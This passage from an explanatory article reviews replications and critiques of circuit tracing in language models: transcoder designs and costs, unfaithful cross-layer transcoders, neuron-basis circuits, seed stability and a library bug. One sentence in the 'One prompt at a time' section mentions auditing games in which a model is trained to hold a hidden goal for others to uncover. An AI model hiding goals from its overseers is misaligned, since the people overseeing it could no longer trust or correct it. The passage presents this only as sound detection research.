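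The groups wrote separate code but did not work in isolation. Lin writes that Anthropic spent a good deal of time helping other interpretability organisations understand the method and implement it properly. Their success is therefore evidence that the method works outside Anthropic, but weaker evidence that someone could implement it from the published papers alone.

### GPT-2 and the year a war ended

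GPT-2 Small should complete the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a two-digit number greater than 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna, who later co-developed circuit-tracer, and two co-authors worked out how the model does this. They found that particular MLP neurons together raise the logits of years after the starting year and lower the logits of years before it. The task is a good test of CLTs because the MLPs do much of the computation. Dunefsky and colleagues applied per-layer transcoders to it in 2024, and Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a new attempt with CLTs and attribution graphs.

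Goodfire trained its CLTs on 100 million tokens of web text. It used 64 features for each of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 Small's residual stream, or 49,152 features per layer and 589,824 across the model's 12 layers. For simplicity, it replaced JumpReLU with plain ReLU, which sets only negative values to zero. The best CLT had an L0 of 79 and a "token accuracy" of 59%, presumably the share of tokens on which the replacement model and GPT-2 agree on the most likely next token. Goodfire calls this consistent with the results of Ameisen and colleagues, whose best replacement model agreed with the 18-layer model half the time. The comparison is loose because Ameisen and colleagues left out the prompts on which their model was most confident.

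Goodfire also wrote its own code for building and pruning graphs, and took only the viewer from Anthropic. It drew one graph, for the prompt about the war that began in 1711. Most of the features start at the token "11" and lead to the last position, where the model makes its prediction, as one would hope. Goodfire then picked the 16 features with the strongest edges into each of the ten most likely outputs, and examined features from this set one at a time without grouping them into supernodes.

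To find out what a feature does, Goodfire repeated a measurement from the 2023 study: how much does the feature add to the logit of each possible ending year? Since a CLT feature can write to several layers, Goodfire first added up its output vectors:

$$\text{score}(f, t) = \left(a_f \sum_{i=\ell}^{12} W_{dec,\,f}^{\ell \to i}\right) \cdot u_t$$

Here $a_f$ is the activation of feature $f$, $\ell$ is its layer, $W_{dec,\,f}^{\ell \to i}$ is the vector it writes at layer $i$, and $u_t$ is the vector from which the model computes the logit of token $t$. Goodfire ran about 100 versions of the prompt with different starting years and computed the score for every two-digit ending. These scores form a grid for each feature, with starting years down the side and ending years along the top.

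### What matched and what did not

These are some of the features that Goodfire picked out for discussion:

| Feature | Starting years that activate it | Ending years it promotes | Where it is most active in ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 425104 | almost any | above 12, and strongly above 60 | on later years in passages full of dates |
| 407684 | almost any | above about 15 | before the largest number in a series, including prices and percentages |
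| 461858 | 6 to 14 | 10 to about 30 | before larger numbers in a series |
| 349410 | 11 only | around 11 | before numbers under 30, as in dates and timestamps |
| 402486 | below 27 | the same low range | before numbers under 31 |
| 399423 | odd years | even years | on "and" in "pros and cons" or "or" in "right or wrong" |
| 475549 | mainly those ending in 1 | those ending in 2 | before the number 2, as in numbered lists |

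The results broadly agree with the 2023 study. The features that most influence the output are usually in the later layers, and they promote large years and suppress small ones. Feature 425104, in layer 8, has the strongest effect on the output "18". One of the texts that activate it contains a date in Roman numerals, so it seems to respond to dates and not just digits.

But Goodfire was puzzled that some of its highest-ranking features barely respond to the starting year. Feature 425104 promotes the ending 62 even for a war that began in 1790. The neurons in the 2023 study depended on the starting year much more clearly.

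The formula partly explains this. The starting year enters it only through a single number, $a_f$, so changing the year can make a feature stronger, weaker or inactive, but cannot change which endings it promotes over others. A single feature therefore cannot compare two numbers, but many features with different ranges can do so together. As an invented example, suppose one feature is active for starting years from 00 to 29 and promotes endings from 30 upwards, while another is active from 30 to 59 and promotes endings from 60 upwards. The model would then predict that a war that began in 1712 ended in 1730 or later, and that one that began in 1745 ended in 1760 or later. More features with narrower ranges would make the comparison more precise.

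Feature 461858 fits this scheme because it is active only for starting years from 6 to 14 and promotes endings just above them. Goodfire suspects that many similar features exist for other starting years, which a graph of the 1711 prompt would not contain. GPT-2's own neurons are limited in nearly the same way, since each also writes one fixed vector. The difference between the two accounts is therefore a matter of degree, though it is noticeable. Goodfire remarks that features as narrow as 349410 look more like special-case lookups than anything in the 2023 results.

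Feature 402486 promotes small numbers, which seems wrong for the task, and Goodfire presents it as an example of unexpected behaviour. It may be less odd than it looks, because most wars last a few years rather than decades. To complete the sentence sensibly, a model needs something to keep the number low as well as something to push it above 11.

The most novel feature is 399423, which promotes even endings and suppresses odd ones when the starting year is odd. It has no clear counterpart in the 2023 circuit. It ranked sixth of 146 features by its effect on the output "20". In ordinary text it is most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, and Goodfire interprets it as an abstract feature for opposites, including even and odd numbers. This interpretation is attractive, but parity has no obvious use in finishing the sentence, and Goodfire concedes that some of these number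 features do not seem immediately relevant to the task.

If Goodfire's interpretation of the feature is right, switching it off should move probability from even years to odd ones, but Goodfire reports no interventions. It considers it an advantage that the CLT found relevant structure without the laborious experiments of the 2023 study. That is an advantage for finding candidate features, but without interventions nobody has shown that GPT-2 relies on these particular ones. The score in the formula measures only a feature's direct contribution to the output, not its effects through later features. Goodfire suggests this as a possible reason why the grids and the text examples sometimes disagree. For instance, feature 349410 responds only to the starting year 11 in the grid, but in ordinary text it is active before many different numbers.

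The choice of features also matters. Goodfire hand-picked the features it discusses from a set produced by one prompt, choosing those with clear or interesting interpretations, whereas the 2023 study combined statistics from many prompts. Goodfire acknowledges that doing the same with CLT features might remove some distractions and leave a cleaner circuit, closer to the known one.

### EleutherAI's libraries and the cost of a cross-layer transcoder

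Goodfire used its implementation internally. EleutherAI released its code as two libraries. Attribute draws attribution graphs and supports CLTs, and clt-training trains the CLTs. The release let anyone check circuit-tracer's graphs against graphs from other code. EleutherAI has also posted trained weights on Hugging Face, including *gpt2-mntss-transcoder-clt-relu-sp10-1b*, a set for GPT-2.

The design of clt-training makes sense only in view of what a CLT costs. Take a model with $L$ layers and a $d$-dimensional residual stream, and give the transcoder $F$ features per layer. With one output vector per PLT feature, and one per CLT feature for each layer it writes to, the numbers of decoder parameters are

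$$N_{PLT} = F\,d\,L, \qquad N_{CLT} = F\,d\,\frac{L(L+1)}{2}$$

and for CLTs the number grows with the square of the depth. For Goodfire's 12 layers, it comes to about 2.9 billion, against 0.45 billion for PLTs with the same features. GPT-2 Small itself has only about 0.12 billion parameters.

Training takes more memory than this because Adam, the usual training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every parameter. Stepan Shabalin, Mateusz Piotrowski, Curt Tigges and two colleagues, who wrote the joint report's part on transcoders, found that they could store the parameters in 16 bits without much harm, but that training became unstable unless the averages had 32 bits. With 16-bit parameters and 32-bit averages, a CLT the size of Goodfire's needs about 7 GB for the parameters and 27 GB for the averages. Shabalin and colleagues had some success with dropping one of the two averages, which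 they were still evaluating, and in some cases with storing the averages in 8 bits.

A CLT also has to learn from all layers at once, whereas researchers can train PLTs a few layers at a time. The standard practice is to run the language model over a large body of text, save its activations, and shuffle them so that the transcoder doesn't see long runs of tokens from the same document. Shabalin and colleagues estimate that storing the activations for 1 billion tokens would require more than 130 terabytes, even for the smallest Llama 3.2 model. That model has 16 layers, each MLP has an input and an output of 2,048 numbers, and each number takes two bytes, which gives 131,072 bytes per token. Most researchers therefore keep a buffer of a million tokens or more and refill it as they go, but even a million tokens take 131 GB.

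EleutherAI's library runs the language model during training and uses the activations immediately instead of buffering them, so the tokens arrive in their original order. Shabalin and colleagues found that skipping the shuffling had little effect on the quality of the finished transcoder but made training less stable. Because the language model is already running, it is easy to train a transcoder on the model's final predictions as well as on its MLP outputs.

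With several GPUs, communication between them can become the bottleneck. Usually each GPU holds some of the features, computes their share of every MLP output, and sends it to the others to be added up. EleutherAI instead has the GPUs exchange only the identities and values of the few active features. In a test on four A40 GPUs, with 524,288 features of which 64 could be active, this used 47.8% of the theoretical computing power, compared with 40% when the team split the work by features. Shabalin and colleagues say a still more efficient scheme is possible but would be hard to add to the library.

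With these savings, a group with a few GPUs can train a modest CLT, but doing so still takes specialist knowledge. Other libraries have followed, including *decode clt* on PyPI, which divides the features among GPUs and can receive activations from a separate server. In *CLT-Forge* (March 2026), Draye, Palit and colleagues still described CLTs as hard to train and analyse at scale, and offered their own library.

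### How much of the original work came back

Hanna, Ameisen and Owen Lewis of Goodfire reviewed the replications in the joint report. They concluded that the new implementations "reproduced many of the findings" of the original work. They found the graphs generally sensible, with both expected and unexpected mechanisms, but also with uninterpretable components and missing pieces. They added that the models were small, so their behaviours were often less exciting than Haiku's.

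All three came from groups that had developed or replicated the method. Those groups were well placed to judge whether the graphs looked right, but they were hardly neutral. At least one success they count, the greater-than features in GPT-2, has no counterpart among the ten case studies, so it is evidence for the method but not about Haiku.

### Which transcoders make the best graphs

Anthropic preferred CLTs based on its own measurements, and because CLTs need so much more compute, that preference was worth checking. According to Lin, four teams shared the work of building and testing eleven transcoder designs. They ran most of the comparisons on GPT-2 and repeated some on Llama 3.2 1B. Their main measure was the replacement score. Keeping more features active can usually improve a transcoder's score but makes the graph harder to read, so the teams compared designs at similar sparsity.

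CLTs did better than PLTs on both models, even when both had the same number of parameters, which confirms Anthropic's result on open-weight models. But Shabalin and colleagues add that PLTs are "not dramatically worse". That is good news for people who had been drawing graphs of Gemma with PLTs since May, and it suggests that a group without the means to train a CLT can still use the method with PLTs, with some loss of completeness.

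The choice of activation function mattered less. JumpReLU gave the best CLTs but took careful tuning, because its settings interact with each other and with the learning rate. If these are set badly, many features die, meaning they never become active on any text. A penalty from the original paper can keep such features alive, but Shabalin and colleagues warn that it can also make a transcoder look better than it is, since some of the rescued features contribute nothing useful. They consider TopK a solid alternative. It keeps the $K$ strongest features in each layer, so the user sets the sparsity directly. A variant, BatchTopK, fixes only the average number of active features over a batch of tokens, so difficult tokens can have more than easy ones.

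Several of the designs were attempts to get the benefit of a CLT more cheaply. One adds a skip connection to a PLT:

$$\hat y = W_{dec}\,a + W_{skip}\,x + b$$

The new term $W_{skip}\,x$ passes the MLP's input to its output through a linear map, with no limit on how many directions it uses, so the features only have to reconstruct what the linear map misses. There was also reason to hope that the term would mimic a CLT. A layer 3 feature's output would pass through the skip connections of layers 4, 5 and so on, and reach later layers in altered form, much as if the feature had a separate output vector for each of them.

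On GPT-2, skip connections reduced the reconstruction error, but the replacement score did not improve, and at most levels of sparsity it got worse. Shabalin and colleagues think this is because the skip connection carries errors as well as features. The input $x$ contains everything that earlier layers wrote, including the parts that their transcoders failed to explain. Suppose that the skip connection supplies 10 units of an MLP's output, of which 7 come from earlier features and 3 from earlier errors. All 10 count towards the reconstruction, but the 3 are treated as unexplained in the replacement score. On Llama, skip connections seemed to give PLTs some advantage, though less than a CLT gives. Even there, PLTs with skip connections had a lower replacement score than ordinary transcoders with the same reconstruction error.

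Another design, the incremental CLT, shares output vectors between features in different layers and can run with about as much computation as a PLT. At equal parameter counts, it performed like a PLT, and adding a skip connection brought its performance close to that of a CLT. This was surprising because skip connections had done little for PLTs, and Shabalin and colleagues were still investigating the reason. They also tried giving each feature the same output vector in all layers, with adjustable scaling, but this did no better.

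The most instructive result came from an attempt at fine-tuning. A normal transcoder learns to imitate each MLP, and nobody checks during training whether the replacement model as a whole makes the same predictions as the original. Small errors in each layer can add up. The teams therefore took a finished skip PLT for GPT-2 and trained it further, this time also penalising the difference between the two models' predictions. They measured that difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

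$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

where $P(t)$ and $Q(t)$ are the probabilities that the original and the replacement model give to token $t$. It is zero if the two agree completely. These were the effects:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from GPT-2's predictions | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Share of variance in MLP outputs left unexplained | 0.226 | 0.23 |
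| Replacement score | 0.723 | 0.705 |

The replacement model's predictions were now much closer to GPT-2's, but the graphs explained slightly less of the output than before. This drop in the score comes from one transcoder and one way of balancing the two goals, and Shabalin and colleagues suspect that a different balance or training target might do better. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a transcoder by how well it imitates the model's answers. The replacement score is also limited, because it measures how much of the influence passes through features, not whether the model actually works through those features. Later faithfulness tests examined that question directly.

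The comparison also produced practical advice on making graphs readable. One can train a transcoder with few active features, or train one with many and prune the graph. When Shabalin and colleagues pruned a feature, they added its output to the error node at the same layer and position, so each removal could lower the replacement score. They pruned transcoders of different sparsity to different degrees and found that combining the two methods worked better than relying entirely on either. The best results came from transcoders with about 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have, which means training for an L0 between 100 and 200 to get a graph with 20 features per token.

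### Addition as a lookup table or a helix

The joint report's most serious caveat concerns addition, one of the ten case studies on Haiku. When Haiku computes 36+59, the pathway that produces the final 5 uses features that act like entries in a table, each for one combination of last digits. Transcoders for small models reveal similar features. But Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark had already studied addition with other methods in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), and found what looks like a quite different mechanism.

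On their account, a language model arranges numbers along a helix. As a number grows, its representation moves steadily in one direction while also going round in circles. On a circle that repeats every ten numbers, each step is a turn of 36 degrees, so numbers with the same last digit share an angle. Adding numbers then means adding angles, which standard trigonometric identities make possible. For example, 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324 degrees. Their sum is 540 degrees, or 180 after subtracting a full turn, which is the angle for 5, the last digit of 15.

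A lookup table and a rotating dial can give the same answer for every pair of numbers, so checking the answers is not enough to distinguish them. They are very different explanations, because the table needs a separate entry for each combination of digits and the dial follows a single rule. Someone who saw only the table might conclude that the model had memorised its sums.

Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen attribute the discrepancy to how transcoders are trained. Training rewards a transcoder for preserving information with few active features, but not for preserving the geometric structure in which the model arranges that information. As a result, they write, transcoders can "shatter" that structure. If the model represents numbers on a circle, for example, a transcoder might keep few features active by assigning each one a short arc, so that one feature responds to numbers ending in 6 and its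 neighbour to numbers ending in 7. Each feature is easy to label, but the labels do not show that the arcs form a circle.

This casts doubt on inferring that a model uses a table from the fact that its graph contains one. The doubt applies to Haiku as well as the open models, since all of the graphs come from tools with the same bias. The table features still respond to real properties of the numbers, and in Anthropic's experiments they affected the answer. A helix in one model also doesn't prove that there is a helix in another. Goodfire noted that its own narrow features for single starting years resemble the entries in the addition table, and it proposed comparing them with the helix to learn what happens to geometric structure when a sparse transcoder replaces the original MLPs.

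### One prompt at a time

Even a perfectly accurate graph covers only one prompt. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen compare it to an execution trace, a record of the steps a program took in one run. A graph can show how a model computed 57+39, but it does not directly show how the model adds any two numbers. Similarly, the Dallas graph shows how Gemma arrived at Austin but reveals little about how models store facts in general.

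Researchers have often found general algorithms, such as the trigonometric one, by studying many related prompts together. To help circuit tracing find them too, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen suggest that future work could automatically merge graphs from many prompts, or train new kinds of replacement model that keep the relations between inputs, so that the features for 6 and 7 would remain recognisable as neighbours.

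Some questions are also hard to answer from a graph of a single output. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Jack Lindsey, who wrote the joint report's closing part, point out that attribution graphs explain why a model gave its answer, but not why it didn't give a different one. A pathway that strongly suppressed a wrong answer may hardly appear in the graph of the right answer. They also ask what happens with prompts of thousands of tokens, where the relevant computation might be concentrated in a few positions or spread over many.

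Error nodes are a more basic obstacle. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen say that there are often too many of them to trace the important circuits. In the fine-tuning experiment, the replacement score of 0.723 means that more than a quarter of the influence on GPT-2's output passed through parts of the computation that the transcoder could not explain, and GPT-2 is among the smallest models studied in this way. A step that is missing from the graph may still have taken place in the unexplained part of the computation.

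Two other groups had recently proposed changes to the method. One change accounts for the computations in attention, and the other replaces transcoders with a different kind of layer. When the joint report came out, no one had reproduced either change on open models. By April 2026, Neuronpedia offered graphs that include attention.

The joint report also leaves open whether attribution graphs are worth their cost. Nanda and Lindsey treat them as one of several ways to form a hypothesis. Perhaps a language model could guess the steps of a task from its description, or an automated search with simple probes could find the relevant concepts for less money. To compare such methods, they suggest auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have secret knowledge or a hidden goal and another tries to discover it. A related idea is to measure which tools help researchers get more quickly from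 noticing a strange behaviour to having a correct, tested explanation.

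## Whether the graphs match the model's own computation (July 2025 to early 2026)

A transcoder can closely reproduce a model's outputs, and pass most of the influence through readable features, while computing those outputs differently from the model. Chris Olah, a co-author of the original circuit tracing papers, calls this mechanistic unfaithfulness. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) argues that researchers underestimated the problem when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE only describes what a model's activations contain, whereas a transcoder replaces a computation, and many different computations can give the same result. The note is informal, and Olah asks readers to treat it like early results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

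### The right output by the wrong route

Olah's example is a single layer that receives a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. Two neurons per number are enough, because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. When Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs, it found almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one particular input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, appear again and again in the training data. With $p$ at only 5% of the data, the transcoder developed an extra feature that contributes

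$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output. Suppose that $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$ (invented values). On the input $p$, the product $p \cdot x$ is 3, so the feature has activation 1 and writes $(1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, which is correct. The layer's own method would use three features here, one for each of the first three numbers. Training penalises active features, so the transcoder saves two of them by memorising $p$. It also alters the three ordinary features so that they stay inactive on this input.

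The two methods give different outputs when the input changes slightly. If the first number drops to 0.9, the real layer returns 0.9, 1 and 1 for the first three outputs. The memorising feature has activation 2.9 − 2 = 0.9 and writes 0.9 in all three places, assuming the ordinary features stay inactive. The second output therefore depends on the first input in the transcoder, but not in the layer. Someone who drew a graph for $p$ would see one feature that recognises the whole pattern, and might conclude that the layer had memorised it.

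Olah found that these features form when repetition and the sparsity penalty are strong enough in combination. Both are common when training a language model's transcoder, and web text contains many repeated notices and licences.

One way to detect the difference is to compare Jacobians. A layer's Jacobian is the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three numbers at $p$, the layer and the memorising feature have

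$$J_{layer} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{feature} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

When Olah penalised the difference between the two Jacobians during training, the memorising feature disappeared, though some ordinary features stayed slightly distorted. Olah doesn't expect the penalty to fix the problem completely. A transcoder can get around the penalty by giving a feature large weights but keeping it barely active. Also, in a real model, where each neuron helps to represent many concepts, part of the Jacobian is a by-product that the transcoder doesn't need to copy.

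The way researchers use transcoders gives some protection against unfaithfulness. A per-layer transcoder has to reproduce the model's state after every layer, with only one nonlinear step for each. Olah compares this to requiring two sorting programs to have the same memory contents after each operation, which would probably make them the same program. A CLT has more freedom, because a feature in the first layer can supply part of the last layer's output.

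### Steps that a cross-layer transcoder can skip

That freedom is the subject of a forum post from February 2026, which also appears on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, set the weights of a two-layer model by hand so that they knew exactly how it worked. Its inputs $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are each 1 or −1. It should answer yes if $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first layer has four neurons:

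$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer has one neuron, which adds up these four values and subtracts 1. If $a$ and $c$ are 1 and $b$ and $d$ are −1, the first layer gives 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the second gives 2 − 1 = 1, which means yes. If $c$ equals $d$ instead, the second layer gives 1 − 1 = 0. The model therefore needs two steps, and the second uses the results of the first.

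Lange and colleagues trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs to a two-layer model. It reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Four of its first-layer features each activate on one of the four inputs whose correct answer is yes, and write that answer directly to the second layer's output. Its graph would show a one-step lookup table. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same model learned the model's real second step, because its first-layer features could not write to the second layer's output.

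The training objective encourages this shortcut. The usual penalty for a CLT depends on the length of all of a feature's output vectors concatenated into one. Four vectors of length 1 have a joint length of $\sqrt{4} = 2$, whereas four separate features, each with one such vector, have lengths that add up to 4. Making an active feature write to more layers therefore adds less to the penalty than activating a separate feature for each layer.

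Nobody knows the true circuit in a real language model, so the evidence there is indirect. Lange and colleagues trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 Small and found that the CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers, while the per-layer transcoders showed no such imbalance. In Gemma 2 2B, they compared graphs from the circuit-tracer team's CLT with graphs from the Gemma Scope transcoders. Nearly all the direct contributions to the top answer came from the first two layers in the CLT graphs, but from all depths in the Gemma Scope graphs. Skipping would produce this pattern, but a CLT that worked as intended would also favour early layers to some extent, because it is meant to represent a lasting feature once, where it first appears.

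Their most concrete example is the MIT software licence, which contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". With per-layer transcoders, Gemma's graph for "sell" contains features for words related to selling and others for present-tense verbs. The verb features are not specific to the licence. They were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of verbs and on none of 20 control prompts, and suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling". They had a similar effect on an invented licence. The CLT graph has no counterpart to these features and connects the answer almost directly to the words of the prompt, as if Gemma had memorised the text.

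The intervention shows that the verb features affect what Gemma writes, which is a good reason to doubt the CLT's account. It does not prove that the per-layer transcoder graph is right, and Lange and colleagues acknowledge that some of that graph's structure may be an artifact of the transcoders. They propose penalizing each output vector separately to remove the incentive, but a reader who tried something similar on Qwen 3 reported little change in how active features were spread over the layers.

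Another reader objected that unfaithfulness only matters if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Lange replied that two methods of multiplication can give the same answer on every input and still be different. The distinction is sensible for anyone asking whether a model reasons or recalls, but a difference that no input could reveal would be hard to establish by experiment.

A CLT with this bias tends to leave out intermediate steps, so the bias should not be the reason a Texas step appears between Dallas and Austin in Gemma. It also makes the absence of an intermediate step in a CLT graph weak evidence that the model lacks one.

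### Circuits made of plain neurons

One way to avoid unfaithful transcoders is to build circuits from the MLP's own neurons, as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. The work came from the research organisation Transluce and Stanford University. Its main test used Llama 3.1 8B and a grammar task, in which the model must choose between, for example, "like" and "likes" after "The athlete that the managers".

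To score a circuit, Arora and colleagues set everything outside it to its average value and measured how much of the preference for the correct verb remained:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

$m$ is the difference between the logits of the two verbs. If $m$ is 5 for the whole model, 1 with every component averaged and 4.6 for the circuit alone, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. They also averaged only the circuit, which should eliminate the preference if the circuit contains everything relevant.

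About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. SAE features did no better at the same circuit size. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons used the MLP's output, after its last matrix has mixed the neurons together. Circuits built from that output had to be about 100 times larger. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by using RelP, a different method of assigning influence. Like an attribution graph, RelP freezes attention and normalisation, but it also treats part of each neuron's nonlinearity as constant. In their set-up, it needs one backward pass, while the older method needs ten. Tests on Gemma 2 2B and 9B gave similar results.

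They then repeated the Dallas experiment on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The automatic search found 257 influential neurons, from which they chose 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the familiar groups, including Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activations in five of the six groups altered the model's top answer. When they suppressed the Texas group, for instance, the model named the capitals of other states. On most of a set of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

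This is good evidence that the Texas step is not an artefact of transcoders. A different team found it in a different model, using the model's own components, and checked it by intervening on the original model. But the researchers knew which groups of neurons to expect, and some of the labels fit loosely. One of the two neurons in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group promotes words ending in "un".

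If neurons give comparably small circuits, a group with little computing power can skip the most computationally demanding part of the method. Using neurons also eliminates the error nodes. But the numerical comparison was with SAEs on a grammar task, so it doesn't show that neurons match a good CLT on every kind of prompt. The circuits are also still large in absolute terms. Keeping over 80% of the effect on the verb took about 100,000 connections between neurons, and Arora and colleagues say a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

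### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Neuron circuits and transcoder circuits may resemble each other because some transcoder features nearly match single neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, looking for features that read and write in nearly the same directions as a single neuron. These features were a minority but were active unusually often. In one transcoder two thirds of the way up Gemma 3 4B, they made up 9% of the features and 64% of the activity. They were rare in early layers.

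The finding is notable because both researchers have ties to Anthropic and Piotrowski helped build circuit-tracer. They also ran a version of Olah's Jacobian test on real models. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3 (1 is a perfect match). The similarity was also about 0.3 with the neuron copies alone, and about 0.05 with all the other features together. So those other features explained almost nothing about how the layer responds to small changes in its input.

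The evidence of causal importance is clearer for addition. Other researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that copy these neurons, and removing the features' contributions reduced the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. This ties the features to neurons that the model uses, but it does not settle whether addition works by a lookup table or a helix.

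Transcoders still have some advantages. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether the best feature for each of 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", was most active on that pair. It was for 76% of the pairs with the transcoder and almost none with neurons. Neurons are also easy to interpret mainly when they are strongly active, because their weaker activations often have unrelated causes. When Gemma translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons that each respond to several things, while transcoder features that combined a few neurons represented "red" more cleanly. It is uncertain how far such clean features exist in the model itself.

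They also looked briefly at CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. This is consistent with the suspicion that long-range connections are the least faithful part of a CLT, though a feature spread over many neurons isn't necessarily wrong.

### Training the same transcoder twice

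If a feature reflects something in the model, retraining the transcoder from different random starting weights should produce it again. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as stable if the second run had one whose reading and writing directions each matched with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

| Features in the transcoder | Stable features | Stable features that copy a neuron | Share of activity from stable features |
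|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 29.6% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 | 24.9% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 13.7% |

Even in the smallest transcoder, more than two thirds of the activity came from features with no close match in the other run. A transcoder about thirty times larger had only slightly more than twice as many stable features. Its number of stable features is close to 20,480, the number of neurons in the layer if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately.

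The unstable features may depend heavily on chance, because many of them stayed close to their random starting directions throughout training in this design. In a transcoder of another design, JumpReLU, most working features moved further, and the researchers found a substantial number of JumpReLU features that were stable without copying neurons. The table therefore doesn't give a failure rate for all transcoders.

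It also compares features rather than finished graphs. A group that retrains a transcoder and redraws the Dallas graph should expect many different feature numbers, but a supernode such as "Texas" could still appear, made up of different features. A Texas group appeared with two separately trained sets of transcoders for Gemma, which suggests that this happens at least sometimes.

Two other studies suggest that the core of a graph is more dependable than its details, although neither varied the training of the transcoder. *CircuitSteer* (2026) builds circuits from SAE features in Gemma 2 2B using different sets of examples, and measures their overlap as the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The overlap was 0.58 for flattery and 0.77 for toxic text. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compares graphs of how a model represents one concept across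 100 prompts. The graphs differed at the edges, but the most predictive features appeared 6 to 21 times more often than random ones.

### A bug in the error nodes

A bug in the circuit-tracer library also distorted some graphs built with skip transcoders, which compute part of an MLP's output with a direct linear map of its input. According to Decode Research's *Releases* page, the library left out this skip connection when calculating error nodes, which inflated the error nodes and the edges leading out of them. Version 0.3.1 fixed the bug on 14 January 2026.

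Suppose an MLP's output is 10, with 6 coming from the features and 3 from the skip connection. The true error is 1, but the old code would have reported 4. The pruning step scales each node's inputs to sum to 1, so a larger error also shrinks the apparent share of every real feature. The graph's replacement score would then be too low, and pruning might remove features that belonged in the graph.

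Decode Research lists graphs made with skip transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 as affected. The Llama graphs matter more for the early replications because Anthropic included that model in its demonstrations from the first release in May 2025. The library then supported only per-layer transcoders, and Shabalin and Piotrowski list the library team's per-layer set for Llama as skip transcoders. Llama graphs from the following seven months may therefore be wrong in this way unless someone has redrawn them. The library had supported the Gemma 3 transcoders for only six days before the fix. Gemma 3's instruction-tuned models had a second bug, which left meaningless error nodes at three positions near the start of the prompt.

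The Dallas and Michael Jordan case studies used Gemma 2 2B with a CLT or the Gemma Scope transcoders, which have no skip connection, so the bug does not affect them. It should not affect the interventions on Llama either, since they don't depend on the graph's error nodes. The joint report found that skip connections lower the replacement score, but the bug would also have lowered it, so that comparison would need repeating if the teams used the faulty calculation.

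### What an intervention can settle

Supporters of the method can answer most of these worries by pointing to the interventions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that matching outputs tests only behaviour, while Anthropic's interventions measure effects on the original model. If a feature pointed in a meaningless direction, pushing the model along it should not change the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento.

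This defence strongly supports the claim that a feature's direction matters to the model, but gives weaker support to the claim that the model arrives at that direction in the way the graph shows. In Olah's toy layer, subtracting what the memorising feature writes would reduce the first three outputs to zero and change anything that relied on them, as the graph predicts, even though the layer contains no such feature. Changing one input at a time would reveal the mistake.

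Constrained patching has a similar weakness with CLTs, because it imposes a feature's predicted outputs over a whole range of layers. If the feature skips a step inside that range, the patch imposes the shortcut too. Lange and colleagues recommend cutting the connection between the layers instead. The behaviour should survive the cut if the later layer merely repeats the same feature, but fail if that layer depends on an intermediate result.

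Some studies don't intervene on the original model. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), for example, describes its interventions as changes to the replacement model with attention frozen. Such a test can show whether the graph describes the replacement model correctly, but not whether that model differs from the original.

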